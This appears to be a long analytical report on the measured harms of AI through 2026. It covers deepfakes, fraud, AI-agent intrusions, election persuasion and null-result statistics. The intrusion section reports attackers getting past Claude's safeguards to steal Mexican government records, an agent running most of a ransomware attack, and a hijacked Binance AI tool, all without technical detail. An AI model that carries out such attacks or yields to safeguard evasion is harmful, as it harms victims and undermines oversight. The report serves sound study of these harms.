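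The videos are also unusually severe. Category A, the most serious class under UK law, accounts for 65% of them, compared with 43% of videos made without AI (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*).

AI material is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation's hotline handles. The foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts 491 reports containing realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193. The foundation confirmed 311,610 reports of abuse material of all kinds that year, so about one in 600 contained realistic AI material. AI's share of videos is much higher. The foundation's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* gives a total of 63,682 criminal videos, and about 5% of them were AI-generated if that total includes AI videos.

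A hotline can count only the images somebody finds, so its analysts may never see a fake nude that a teenager makes of a classmate and shows to friends on a phone. The charity's counts also leave out adults. A survey asking people whether anyone had made such an image of them would give a better estimate of the total harm.

The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a European Union ban on nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, on 2 December 2026. A package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, introduced the ban. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who steered the package as its rapporteur. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the law now prohibits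 AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that make child abuse material. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban. But the threat of a large fine does little to deter an anonymous operator outside Europe, so regulators will probably need help from the payment companies, search engines and app stores that connect such sites with customers.

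### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Scammers clone voices to pose as a relative in trouble on the phone, and use deepfakes to promote fake investments. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. For comparison, the FBI puts losses from all romance and confidence scams that year at $929 million. AARP, an organization for older Americans, estimates that older people lost $352 million of the AI total.

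The AI total is small beside online crime as a whole. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives overall losses of $20.877 billion across more than a million complaints, so complaints that mention AI account for about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. The difference is more likely to arise because AI turns up most in investment fraud, which was already the costliest kind, than because AI makes scams more lucrative. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the AI-related losses to investment scams. That leaves at most $261 million for all other AI-related fraud, including the widely publicized family-emergency calls.

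The $893 million could be lower or higher than the losses AI actually caused. The FBI warns that its count may be too low, and SecureWorld describes the figure as a minimum. Many victims never file a complaint, and someone who believed a cloned voice may never learn that it was fake. But the count can also be too high, because some complaints may mention AI when the scammer didn't use it. For example, someone who lost money to a fake investment that promised profits from an "AI trading system" could mention AI in a complaint even if the scammers used only a website and a salesman.

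Some victims of AI-assisted scams would have lost their money to the same kind of scam without AI. More than 90% of investment fraud losses came from complaints not tied to AI, so the old methods evidently work. If a quarter of the AI-related losses would not have happened without AI, then AI added about $220 million, or 1% of all reported losses. The quarter is an invented figure, and nobody has published a measured one.

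The FBI had never included a section on AI in this report before, so the official numbers show that fraud involving AI is large, but not how fast it has grown.

### Intrusions in which AI did much of the work

An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer, instead of only answering questions. In 2026, security companies described several break-ins in which agents did much of the technical work. The companies' accounts differ in how much humans did and in how well outsiders could check the claims.

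In the largest theft, hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records, Live Science reported. The campaign targeted nine government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The security company Gambit found that Anthropic's Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity. The attackers wrote more than 1,000 prompts that led to more than 5,000 commands, so a human was still giving about one instruction for every five commands. Claude refused some requests, but the attackers got past its safeguards within 40 minutes.

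Gambit says the attackers took 195 million identities and tax records. That is more than the population of Mexico, so the total presumably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the national electoral institute, one of the alleged victims, had found no breach, and that the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems. OpenAI said its models had refused to help, but Gambit says one of them sorted the stolen files. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, which gave it a reason to make the case sound dramatic. Still, Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, so there is little doubt that somebody used Claude in a serious attack. It is unclear what, if anything, the attackers did with the data.

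In late June 2026, an AI agent ran most of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* describes how the agent stole credentials, moved through the network, encrypted and destroyed data, and delivered the ransom note. When one step failed, the agent had a corrected version running 31 seconds later. Many people at first understood Sysdig, the security company that discovered the attack and named the attacker JadePuffer, to mean that no human took part. Michael Clark of Sysdig later told CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers, and apparently obtained one important password in an earlier break-in. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* focuses on this correction. Aaron Walton, an analyst quoted in Expel's *The “first”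 fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, also objects that many reports discuss only the model and leave out the person directing it.

In November, Google researchers reported what they believe is the first attack in which AI carried out the whole intrusion without human involvement, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The system looked for flaws in widely used software and exploited them automatically, and the data on its server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Someone still had to build and start the system. In a September case, an agent reached files and data at a Spanish company, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans*, though the investigation was still open.

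So far, the attacks with the least human involvement have not been the most damaging. The Mexican campaign needed the most human prompting and produced by far the biggest known haul. JadePuffer had one known victim. In the case of the French websites, Google's researchers have described the automation in much more detail than any damage.

AI may matter more by increasing the number of attacks. Claims Journal cites an Amazon finding that a small group used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices across dozens of countries. In August 2026, Google counted 22 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's makers know of them, up from a monthly average of 11 earlier in the year and 8 in 2025. But one month is a short period, and Google's count includes zero-days that attackers found without AI. A high count can also overstate the threat.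 After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most were probably AI-generated, and most did not work.

### The Binance theft

At the end of October 2026, North Korean hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, reports that other companies froze about $2.5 billion of it, leaving a net loss of roughly $3.8 billion. Even the net loss is more than four times the FBI's figure for all AI-related fraud in 2025. If the theft counts as an AI harm, it is far larger than the others that have a dollar estimate.

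Commentators describe AI's role in the attack very differently. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Changpeng Zhao, Binance's co-founder, told the Oxford Union that cryptocurrency firms suffer three or four hacks a day as AI aids attackers. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blames employees who were "vibe coding", or letting AI write their software. Roberts saw no evidence that AI agents directly carried out the attack, but thought its speed suggested that the hackers used AI to improve their methods.

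The security executive Ori Segal disagreed with much of this in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. The attackers had hijacked one of Binance's AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. He thought that step was new but the rest of the theft was conventional. "None of it required a model," he said.

Segal runs a company that sells protection against deceptive video calls, so he may have had reasons to stress the human side. But his account lists the steps and explains why all but the one involving the hijacked tool could be done without AI, while Zhao's gives an exchange that lost billions a convenient excuse. On Segal's reading, AI's contribution depends on whether the hackers could have reached those two computers some other way. If they could, AI added little to the loss, but if not, the hijacked tool may have been essential,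 even though it did only a small part of the work. No public evidence settles which is true, so it would be a mistake either to add the $6.3 billion to a total for AI-enabled crime or to treat AI's contribution as zero.

### What these harms have in common

Four features could explain why these harms grew while the others stayed small. Few steps separate the AI's output from the harm, the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone, a failed attempt is very easy to repeat, and the attacker can see immediately whether an attempt worked. The table compares all six harms on these features. Its entries are judgements, and several are debatable.

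| Harm | Few steps left for people? | No one to persuade? | Cheap to retry? | Result clear at once? | Measured harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large |
| Fraud | No | No | Mostly | Often | Large, AI's share unclear |
| Intrusion | Increasingly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Large, AI's share unclear |
| Election deepfakes | No | No | Until election day | No | Small or undetected |
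| Covert chatbot persuasion | Yes, for the chatbot's owner | No | Limited | No | Small |
| Novice virus work | No | Yes | No | No | Small or undetected |

Sexual deepfakes meet all of these conditions. Making the image is already a violation, and sharing it takes one more step. The victim can suffer even if viewers don't believe the image is real. The maker can tell by looking whether an image is good enough and, if it isn't, generate another. A political deepfake is just as easy to make, but its maker cannot see whether it changed a vote, and once the votes are in, it is too late to try again.

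Intrusion fits less neatly because a break-in has many steps, and it matters how many of them people still have to do. Nearly all of them take place inside computers, where an agent can attempt them, and gains at several steps multiply. The agent also gets immediate feedback, since a command either runs or returns an error, as in JadePuffer's 31-second correction. A novice in the laboratory trial, by contrast, had to wait days to find out whether a batch of cells had survived, and then spend days more on another attempt.

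Repeated intrusion attempts still risk detection. Otto reports that the automated tools leave plenty of traces, which gives defenders a chance to notice and block them. Each failure does more harm to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, as a spy usually does, than to a criminal who can move on to another target.

### Where the pattern fails

Fraud is the biggest problem for this explanation. The victim has to believe the scammer, and somebody then has to collect the money and hide it. Based on the first two features, fraud should have had small measured effects, as election deepfakes did.

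Unlike a political campaign, a scammer can profit from a very low success rate. Chen and colleagues assumed that a political ad persuades one viewer in 2,000, a rate that would rarely decide an election. If one person in 2,000 falls for a scam and loses $40,000, the average in the FBI's AI-related complaints, the scammer earns $20 per person contacted. People who lose more are probably more likely to complain, so the true average is lower, but an automated call costs far less than $20. Scammers can also target only lonely or worried people. A campaign has to win over many voters by election day, and gets nothing if it falls just short.

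This suggests replacing "nobody has to be persuaded" with a broader condition that covers both exceptions: each small success must be worth something on its own. Fraud and intrusion meet this condition because an attacker can make money from a single victim. Election deepfakes usually do not meet it, and neither does a half-finished virus. The petitions in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues meet it because every signature counts, and the chatbots had a large effect there even though they had to persuade people.

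This way of rescuing an explanation is suspiciously easy, however. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, so somebody who already knows the outcomes of only six harms will nearly always find features that separate them. The harms were also not a random sample, since the large ones were included because of their size. A fair test would apply the features to harms that nobody used to devise them, and record the predictions before looking at the results. For example, fake receipts for expense claims should have grown quickly, because an employee can check a fake by eye and makes money from each one that gets through. AI recruitment for terrorist groups should have grown much less, because a recruiter needs to change somebody's deepest commitments over months.

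The two halves of the table also use different measures. Researchers judged chatbot persuasion and novice biology against a comparison group without AI, while the figures for the large harms are totals of images, dollars or attacks. A total would make election deepfakes look large too, given how much campaigns spent on AI-made ads in 2026, and a comparison group might make AI-enabled fraud look small. The choice of measure matters least for sexual deepfakes, because each image is itself a harm, so counting images comes close to measuring the harm. For fraud and intrusion, part of the contrast with the small effects may come from the difference in measures.

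### Which predictions people remember

Dramatic predictions of AI harm have failed repeatedly, but most of those failures involve the same fear about elections. Kapoor and Narayanan list three alarms about misinformation between 2019 and 2023, and the warnings about 2024 and 2026 make five. All five assume that voters will believe what they see. If that assumption is wrong, all five predictions fail, so five failures provide little more evidence about AI harms in general than one.

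Failed predictions about elections are also unusually memorable because an election has a date, and journalists can report the next day that the predicted deepfakes did not appear. Child abuse material and fraud grow gradually, so there is no set day for checking predictions about them. When they do grow, the increase is covered in annual reports and crime stories, and few people go back to find out who predicted it.

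Research ethics adds to the imbalance. A university can pay volunteers to argue with a chatbot about the minimum wage, or let them try to produce a harmless virus, and compare them with a control group, but it cannot randomly assign people to have fake nudes made of them or to lose their savings. The harms that controlled studies can safely reproduce may well be among the milder ones, and randomized trials miss sexual deepfakes almost entirely.

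Selection also works in the other direction, favouring reports of harm. Security companies gain from announcing the first attack of its kind, and attacks that fail quietly rarely get a name. Charities and police forces also have reasons to publicise whichever harms are rising fastest. Neither the reported failures of prediction nor the reported successes are therefore a representative sample.

Nobody appears to have scored a full list of predictions about AI harms. Kapoor and Narayanan collected only alarms about misinformation, and the forecasters before the laboratory trial gave numbers for only one experiment. A proper scorecard would include every prediction made in a given period, selected by a rule that doesn't depend on outcomes, and separate judges would decide which ones came true. Most of the statements from 2023 would still be too vague to score. Excluding them would leave a short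 list of predictions, mainly from people willing to be precise, who may be better or worse forecasters than the rest.

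## What a null result can and cannot rule out

Two of the most important findings so far are null results: the hypothetical referendum result in the eight-week persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues, and the completion rate result in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Both are also consistent with effects large enough to worry about, and we can calculate how large with simple arithmetic.

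### The smallest effect a study can detect

Suppose a chatbot raises support for a policy by 2 percentage points. If researchers measured this effect many times with new participants, their estimates would vary, perhaps 3 points, then 0.5, then 2.2. The standard error describes how widely those estimates scatter around the true effect. It shrinks as the sample grows, but halving it takes four times as many people.

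To pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, because half of the estimates would fall short of the truth. The usual target for statistical power is 80%, and to reach it the effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

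smallest reliably detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

A study that tests for an effect in either direction at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect 2.8 times its standard error. A post on a statistics blog, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), uses this rule. *Minimum Detectable Effects* (Bloom, 1995) gives a multiple of 2.49 for studies that test in one direction only, because the cutoff for significance is then 1.65 standard errors instead of 1.96. In either case, a study will sometimes detect a smaller effect, and it will miss an effect exactly at the multiple one time in five.

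### A 1-point shift in the persuasion experiment

On the yes-or-no question about a universal basic income, the standard error was 1.36 percentage points, so the smallest reliably detectable shift was about 3.8 points (2.8 × 1.36). A true shift of 1 point could decide a close race, but an experiment of this size would find it significant only about 11% of the time. Velez and colleagues tested only for movement in the intended direction, which lowers the detectable shift to about 3.4 points but raises the chance of detecting a 1-point shift only to 18%.

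A moderately bigger budget would not solve this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point shift with the ordinary two-sided test, the study would need roughly 37,000 people, about 14.5 times its sample of 2,566. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters to get that sample. At the same response rate, they would have to email about 72 million, but the voter files of their three states contain email addresses for only 13 million.

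The experiment's main measure averaged three questions answered on five-point scales. It was more sensitive than a yes-or-no coding because it also counted shifts within one side, such as from strongly opposing the policy to somewhat opposing it. The standard error was 0.018 SD, so the smallest reliably detectable effect was about 0.05 SD. The estimated effect of 0.034 SD was smaller than that, but it was statistically significant in the one-sided test.

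The overt conversation moved the main measure by 0.36 SD and the yes-or-no item by 21 points. If the same ratio held for covert persuasion, 0.034 SD would correspond to about 2 points instead of the 1 point estimated directly. This conversion is rough, but 2 points is well inside the confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7. The top of that interval is far below 21 points, so the experiment is good evidence that covert persuasion of this kind doesn't cause large shifts in opinion, but very poor evidence about whether it could change the result of a close election.

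### Nine finishers in the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the web-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core sequence. This is a large effect, nearly tripling the odds of finishing from 0.23 to 0.68. About 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect a difference that large.

The tasks were much harder than pilot testing had suggested. Only nine people in the trial finished, four of them with AI, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The web group's completion rate was 6.6%. Doubling the odds of success would raise that rate to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. The researchers calculated afterwards that they had 36% power to detect the doubling and 73% to detect the tripling. They would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have 80% power to detect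 a doubling.

A null result is weak evidence when the trial would probably have produced one even if AI had an effect. A likelihood ratio can measure this by dividing the chance of a null result if AI does nothing by the chance if AI has some particular effect. The trial used a one-sided 5% test, so the chance if AI does nothing is about 0.95.

| True effect of AI on the odds | Completion rate with AI | Chance of a significant result | Chance of a null result | How far the null favors "no effect" |
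|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 5% | 95% | – |
| Doubled | about 12% | 36% | 64% | 0.95 / 0.64 ≈ 1.5 |
| Tripled | about 17% | 73% | 27% | 0.95 / 0.27 ≈ 3.5 |

Someone who initially thought no effect and a doubling were equally likely should now put them at 60% and 40%, a ratio of 1.5. For no effect against a tripling, the split would be 78% to 22%, a ratio of about 3.5. *Replication of "null results"* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2023) gives the conventional thresholds for such ratios as 3 for "substantial" evidence and 10 for "strong". The null result is therefore barely substantial evidence against a tripling and falls well short of that against a doubling. With the 90% power that the researchers had planned for, the ratio would have been 9.5.

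These ratios use only one fact about the trial, that its main test was not significant. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015), which makes the corresponding calculation for significant results, points out that the answer changes once the actual data are used. Here the data strengthen the case for no effect over a large benefit, because the AI group had slightly fewer finishers than the web group (4 of 77 against 5 of 76). With these counts, the ratios in favor of no effect rise to about 2.4 against a doubling and 6 against a tripling. Against an improvement of about a third, which the researchers' later pooled analysis suggested, the ratio is only about 1.3, so the main result hardly distinguishes that improvement from no effect.

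### When "not detected" can become "negligible"

Researchers who want to call an effect negligible first have to decide how small is too small to matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends choosing that threshold before seeing the data. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out a larger effect in either direction. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval has to fall between the negative and positive thresholds.

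For the yes-or-no item in the persuasion experiment, that interval runs from about −1.2 to 3.3 points. It excludes a shift of 5 points but not a shift of 1 point, so whether the effect can be called negligible depends on how small a shift the reader cares about. In the laboratory trial, the interval for the core sequence includes a 2.6-fold improvement, which few people would call negligible for a step towards making a virus.

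Scientists in other fields often don't check whether a null result rules out a meaningful effect. Pawel and colleagues reanalysed 15 effects that a large project in cancer biology had treated as null results and then tried to replicate. The project counted 11 of them as successful replications because neither the original nor the repeat was significant. Only 4 of the 15 passed an equivalence test with a generous threshold, and the rest were inconclusive. Under the project's standard, a very small study would count as a successful replication of nearly any null result.

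### Elections have no comparison group

An election counts every vote, so its result has no sampling error, but no one can observe how the same election would have gone without a particular ad. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) reports that a candidate for mayor in Louisiana said a deepfake ad was one reason he lost. The vote totals can't show whether he is right, just as they can't for Thomas Massie's similar claim.

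Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation* quotes Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute as saying that "there remains no evidence AI has impacted the result of an election". That was accurate, but vote totals would rarely provide such evidence even if AI had affected the result. Support for a party routinely moves by several points between elections because of the economy, the candidates and turnout, so a 1-point effect from a fake would be indistinguishable from those changes. To detect it, a campaign would have to show an ad in randomly chosen areas and compare the votes there with the votes elsewhere, but campaigns have little reason to withhold an ad they think works.

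### Fakes that nobody found

The 78 cases reviewed in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay are the ones that WIRED had come across. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes how hard it is to assemble a more complete set. The New York University team asked political consultants for examples of AI in campaigns, with help from the consultants' trade association, but received very few. They also invited the public to send examples. Research assistants then searched Meta's and Google's political ad archives by hand for ads labeled "digitally created", because the downloadable data didn't include the label. The team collected 71 examples in total and concluded that there is too little data to say whether AI damaged the 2024 election.

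Software can search for fakes that nobody has noticed. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran an image detector over 187,778 posts from the week of the vote and flagged about 11,000, or 5.9%. Most had nothing to do with deceiving voters, and many were jokes, art or edited logos, so they would not all belong on a list like the New York team's. Still, the count suggests that hand-made catalogues contain a tiny fraction of what circulates.

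This much wider search also found that deepfakes had little reach. They drew 0.5% of the views on X, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. However, realistic images made to resemble news were less common but got more views than most other political deepfakes.

In a test, the detector missed 22% of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real images. Correcting for both errors would put the true share of deepfakes at about 6.6%, but this assumes the test fakes were typical. The researchers had confirmed those 163 fakes by tracing them online and inspecting their metadata. A fake good enough to pass those checks would not have been in the test, so nobody knows how often the detector catches such fakes.

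It also covered only images on public platforms. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella found very little AI content among some 2,000 viral items from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups in rural India that outsiders normally cannot see. This is some reassurance about private messaging, but the items date from August to October 2023, when the tools were worse and India's 2024 election was still months away. The sample would also miss a fake that reached only one village, because it would not have gone viral.

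### Rare harms and slow ones

An average doesn't show how an effect was spread across people. The 0.034 SD in the persuasion experiment could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in twenty moved by 0.68 SD and nobody else moved. The difference may not matter much for a referendum, where votes are summed, but it matters a great deal for a harm that one person can cause alone.

If one novice in a thousand could do something dangerous in a laboratory only with AI's help, there is a 93% chance that the laboratory trial's AI group of 77 people included no such person. If it did include one, the result would have been one extra finisher, which researchers could not have distinguished from chance. Larger trials would help only up to a point, since finding a one-in-a-million case by random sampling would take millions of participants. For harms that rare, researchers have to look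 for cases directly, by investigating incidents or testing unusually capable people.

Measures of reach can also miss rare but serious harms. A deepfaked scandal that ends one councillor's career would add almost nothing to harmful deepfakes' share of views nationally.

Short studies can also miss slow effects. Stockwell said his team remained worried about a "persistent erosion of confidence" in what is real online. Suppose that deepfakes reduce the share of people who trust election results by 1 percentage point a year. The loss would be serious after ten years, but only about 0.15 points after eight weeks. An eight-week experiment as precise as the persuasion trial would miss this decline, because it could reliably detect only changes of 3.8 points or more on a yes-or-no question.

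Running the study for longer wouldn't be enough to detect a general fall in trust. The comparison group would live in the same country, read the same news about deepfakes and lose confidence at much the same rate, so the difference between the groups could stay near zero while trust fell in both. Surveys that follow a population over many years could reveal the fall, but researchers could not easily tell how much of it was due to AI.

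Even modest follow-up is rare because it costs money. Velez and colleagues had registered a plan to survey everybody again four weeks after the experiment, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. Cancelling made sense for the covert effect, but it also means nobody knows how much of the overt conversation's effect, which was ten times as large, would have lasted a month.

### Errors that make effects look bigger

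Weak measurement can also exaggerate harm. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos of a politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged the politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. This is good evidence of how such a video affects people who watch it, but it overstates the effect on voters as a whole, because participants were made to watch and many voters would never see the video.

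Low statistical power can exaggerate effects too. In an underpowered study, an estimate has to be unusually large to be statistically significant, so the significant estimates tend to be too large. In an example from *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the significant results of a study with 10% power overstate the true effect more than threefold on average.

The covert persuasion result could be somewhat inflated in this way. If the true effect were 0.017 SD, half the published estimate, about a quarter of experiments this size would still find a significant effect, and the estimates from those significant experiments would average about 0.04 SD. The problem is smaller when researchers register their main analysis in advance, as these did, and report it however it turns out. It is a bigger concern for readers who remember only the significant findings from many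 studies.

### Did precautions prevent the harm?

Some people accept that AI did little damage in 2024 and credit the warnings. In a post-election commentary, the R Street Institute, a US think tank, says that months of news coverage, announcements by police and celebrities, and a February 2024 agreement among technology companies had largely removed the element of surprise. It adds that people could still detect deepfakes of well-known figures and quickly debunked those of Kamala Harris and Taylor Swift. Its last reason is luck. Trump won clearly and Harris conceded the next day, which left little time to spread fakes about the count.

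This explanation is plausible, but a quiet election is not evidence for it. Testing it requires comparing places, people or periods with and without the precaution. For example, if surprise was the main danger, people who had not seen the warnings should have believed more fakes than similar people who had. If the clear result helped keep fakes down, many more should appear about the next disputed count.

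Gueorguieva and colleagues made one such comparison using state laws. They measured AI-generated text and images in the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 American candidates from 2023 to 2025, when many states restricted deceptive AI content in elections or required labels on it. In a simple comparison, candidates in states with a ban used about 15% more AI content than candidates in states with no such law. This is probably because states where campaigns were already using AI were quicker to act, since bans are unlikely to encourage its use.

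To get around this, the researchers compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, while allowing for changes elsewhere in the same year. They found no overall difference. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI content under a law, but the researchers warn against concluding that the laws caused this. Even if the laws did nothing, three separate tests, one for each level of office, would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result.

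The finding doesn't show that the laws failed, either. Most of them cover only "materially deceptive" content, while the study counted everything from a digitally improved photograph to a biography drafted by a chatbot. A law could stop every deceptive deepfake in a state without visibly changing that total. The measurements were also noisy, which makes any difference between states harder to see. When the researchers tested their image detector on 340 pictures, half of them AI-made, it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the real ones (5.2% of the whole sample). The detector flagged only 6.1% of campaign images, so many of the flagged images could be real.

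Evidence on other precautions is mixed. Dan found that journalists' fact checks reduced the damage from fake scandal videos, which suggests that debunking works on people who see both the fake and the correction. Removal by platforms probably doesn't explain the low reach of deepfakes in Canada. Livernoche and colleagues found that six months after the election, 13.8% of the deepfake posts on X had disappeared, compared with 13.0% of other posts. X could still have shown the fakes to fewer people without deleting them, which these figures don't measure.

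Precautions are easier to assess in the two trials, because the researchers controlled most of them. In the persuasion experiment, the chatbot's developers might have trained it to resist manipulating users. Refusals may have weakened the effect a little, but they can't explain a tenfold gap, because in simulated tests DeepSeek argued its assigned side in 45 of 60 exchanges and Claude in 53 of 60.

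Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial with the models' safety classifiers switched off, so the classifiers cannot explain why AI did not increase the number of participants who finished. Restrictions on buying equipment or biological materials cannot explain it either, because the researchers supplied both. The problems they describe are wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials, not refusals by the models. Classifiers and controls on materials may still help explain why no novice has carried out an AI-assisted biological attack in the real world, where both apply.

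## Whether the effects are capped or still growing

A careful study can show that an effect of AI is small today, but only repeating the test with newer models can show whether it is small because of a lasting limit or because the models are still at an early stage. Researchers have come fairly close to doing that for political persuasion. In laboratory biology, the one large trial tested models that developers have since replaced several times.

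### Campaigns had small effects before chatbots

The case for a lasting limit on persuasion starts with campaigns run by people. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential race on 34,000 people, in 59 experiments between March and Election Day. Each experiment randomly assigned people to see either a campaign ad or a car insurance ad, then asked them about the candidates. On average, a campaign ad moved ratings of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

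Coppock and colleagues found hardly any evidence that the small average effects of political ads hide large effects on particular voters or in particular circumstances, as political scientists had long suspected. Attack ads worked about as well as promotional ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts. Using AI to find the best message for each voter may therefore add little persuasive effect.

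*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* covers a larger archive of 617 ads that 51 US campaigns tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. The ads varied in persuasiveness by a small but meaningful amount, and common theories about what makes an ad work were not much help in predicting the best ones. An AI system that wrote and tested thousands of ads might therefore find somewhat better ones than a consultant would.

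The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman studied campaign contact outside surveys, combining 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), they concluded that the best estimate of its effect on people's choice of candidate is zero. They found effects in two rare cases. In one, a candidate had unusually unpopular positions and opponents spent heavily on identifying persuadable voters. In the other, the contact came long before election day and researchers measured its effect immediately, but that effect later decayed.

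These results show how hard it is to change a vote in a general election, but they don't show whether the limit comes from the voters or from the format of the messages. Unlike a 30-second ad, a chatbot can answer objections. In the comparison by Chen, Kalla and Le, chatbots were more persuasive than a campaign ad on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, so format seems to matter. But voters in a presidential race hear constantly from both sides, so any new message, including a chatbot's, has little to add. If both parties had equally persuasive chatbots, much of their effect could cancel out.

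### Larger models and single messages

Researchers can test for a ceiling on AI's own persuasiveness by comparing models of different sizes. For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten US political issues, then tested the messages in an experiment with 25,982 Americans. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The effect rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. They estimated that a model ten times as large would move opinion about 2.9 points more (1.26 × ln 10).

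Each further 2.9 points would require another tenfold increase in model size, so returns diminish sharply. The two most advanced models in the test, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a 7-billion-parameter model that was probably at least 40 times smaller.

A logarithmic curve never goes completely flat, so the curve alone doesn't imply a ceiling. The case for a ceiling depends on why larger models did better. The researchers scored each message on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After they controlled for this score, model size made no detectable difference. The best models already had perfect scores, so if larger models did better only because they made fewer of these basic mistakes, making the best ones larger shouldn't help. The researchers warned that models trained specifically to persuade might still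 be more persuasive.

Later data are consistent with a ceiling on how persuasive a single message can be. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the British study of chatbot persuasion, also tested 200-word messages by two OpenAI models. Its published comparisons imply effects of about 7.2 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 was trained with an estimated five times as much computing power. The figures come from separate experiments on different sets of issues, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

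### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The same models were more persuasive in a conversation than in a single message, GPT-4o by 41% and GPT-4.5 by 52%. To find out what else made models more persuasive, the researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

They separated scale from post-training, which usually change together when a company releases a new model. They measured scale by the computing power used in initial training, when a model learns to predict text. Post-training is the further training that turns such a model into a useful assistant. They also varied the instructions and how much the chatbot knew about the person.

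| Change | Gain in persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 points | Better among models with identical post-training, mixed among commercial ones |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 points | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.32 points | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
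| Training on past successful conversations (open models) | 0.26 points, not significant | 4.9 points more accurate claims |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points | 16 points fewer accurate claims for the newer GPT-4o |
| Personalising the argument | 0.43 points | – |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the 3.5-point gain came from post-training alone. The fitted curve predicts a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundred times the computing power of the leading models of the time. Someone who tracked only model size would therefore have missed the main source of improvement.

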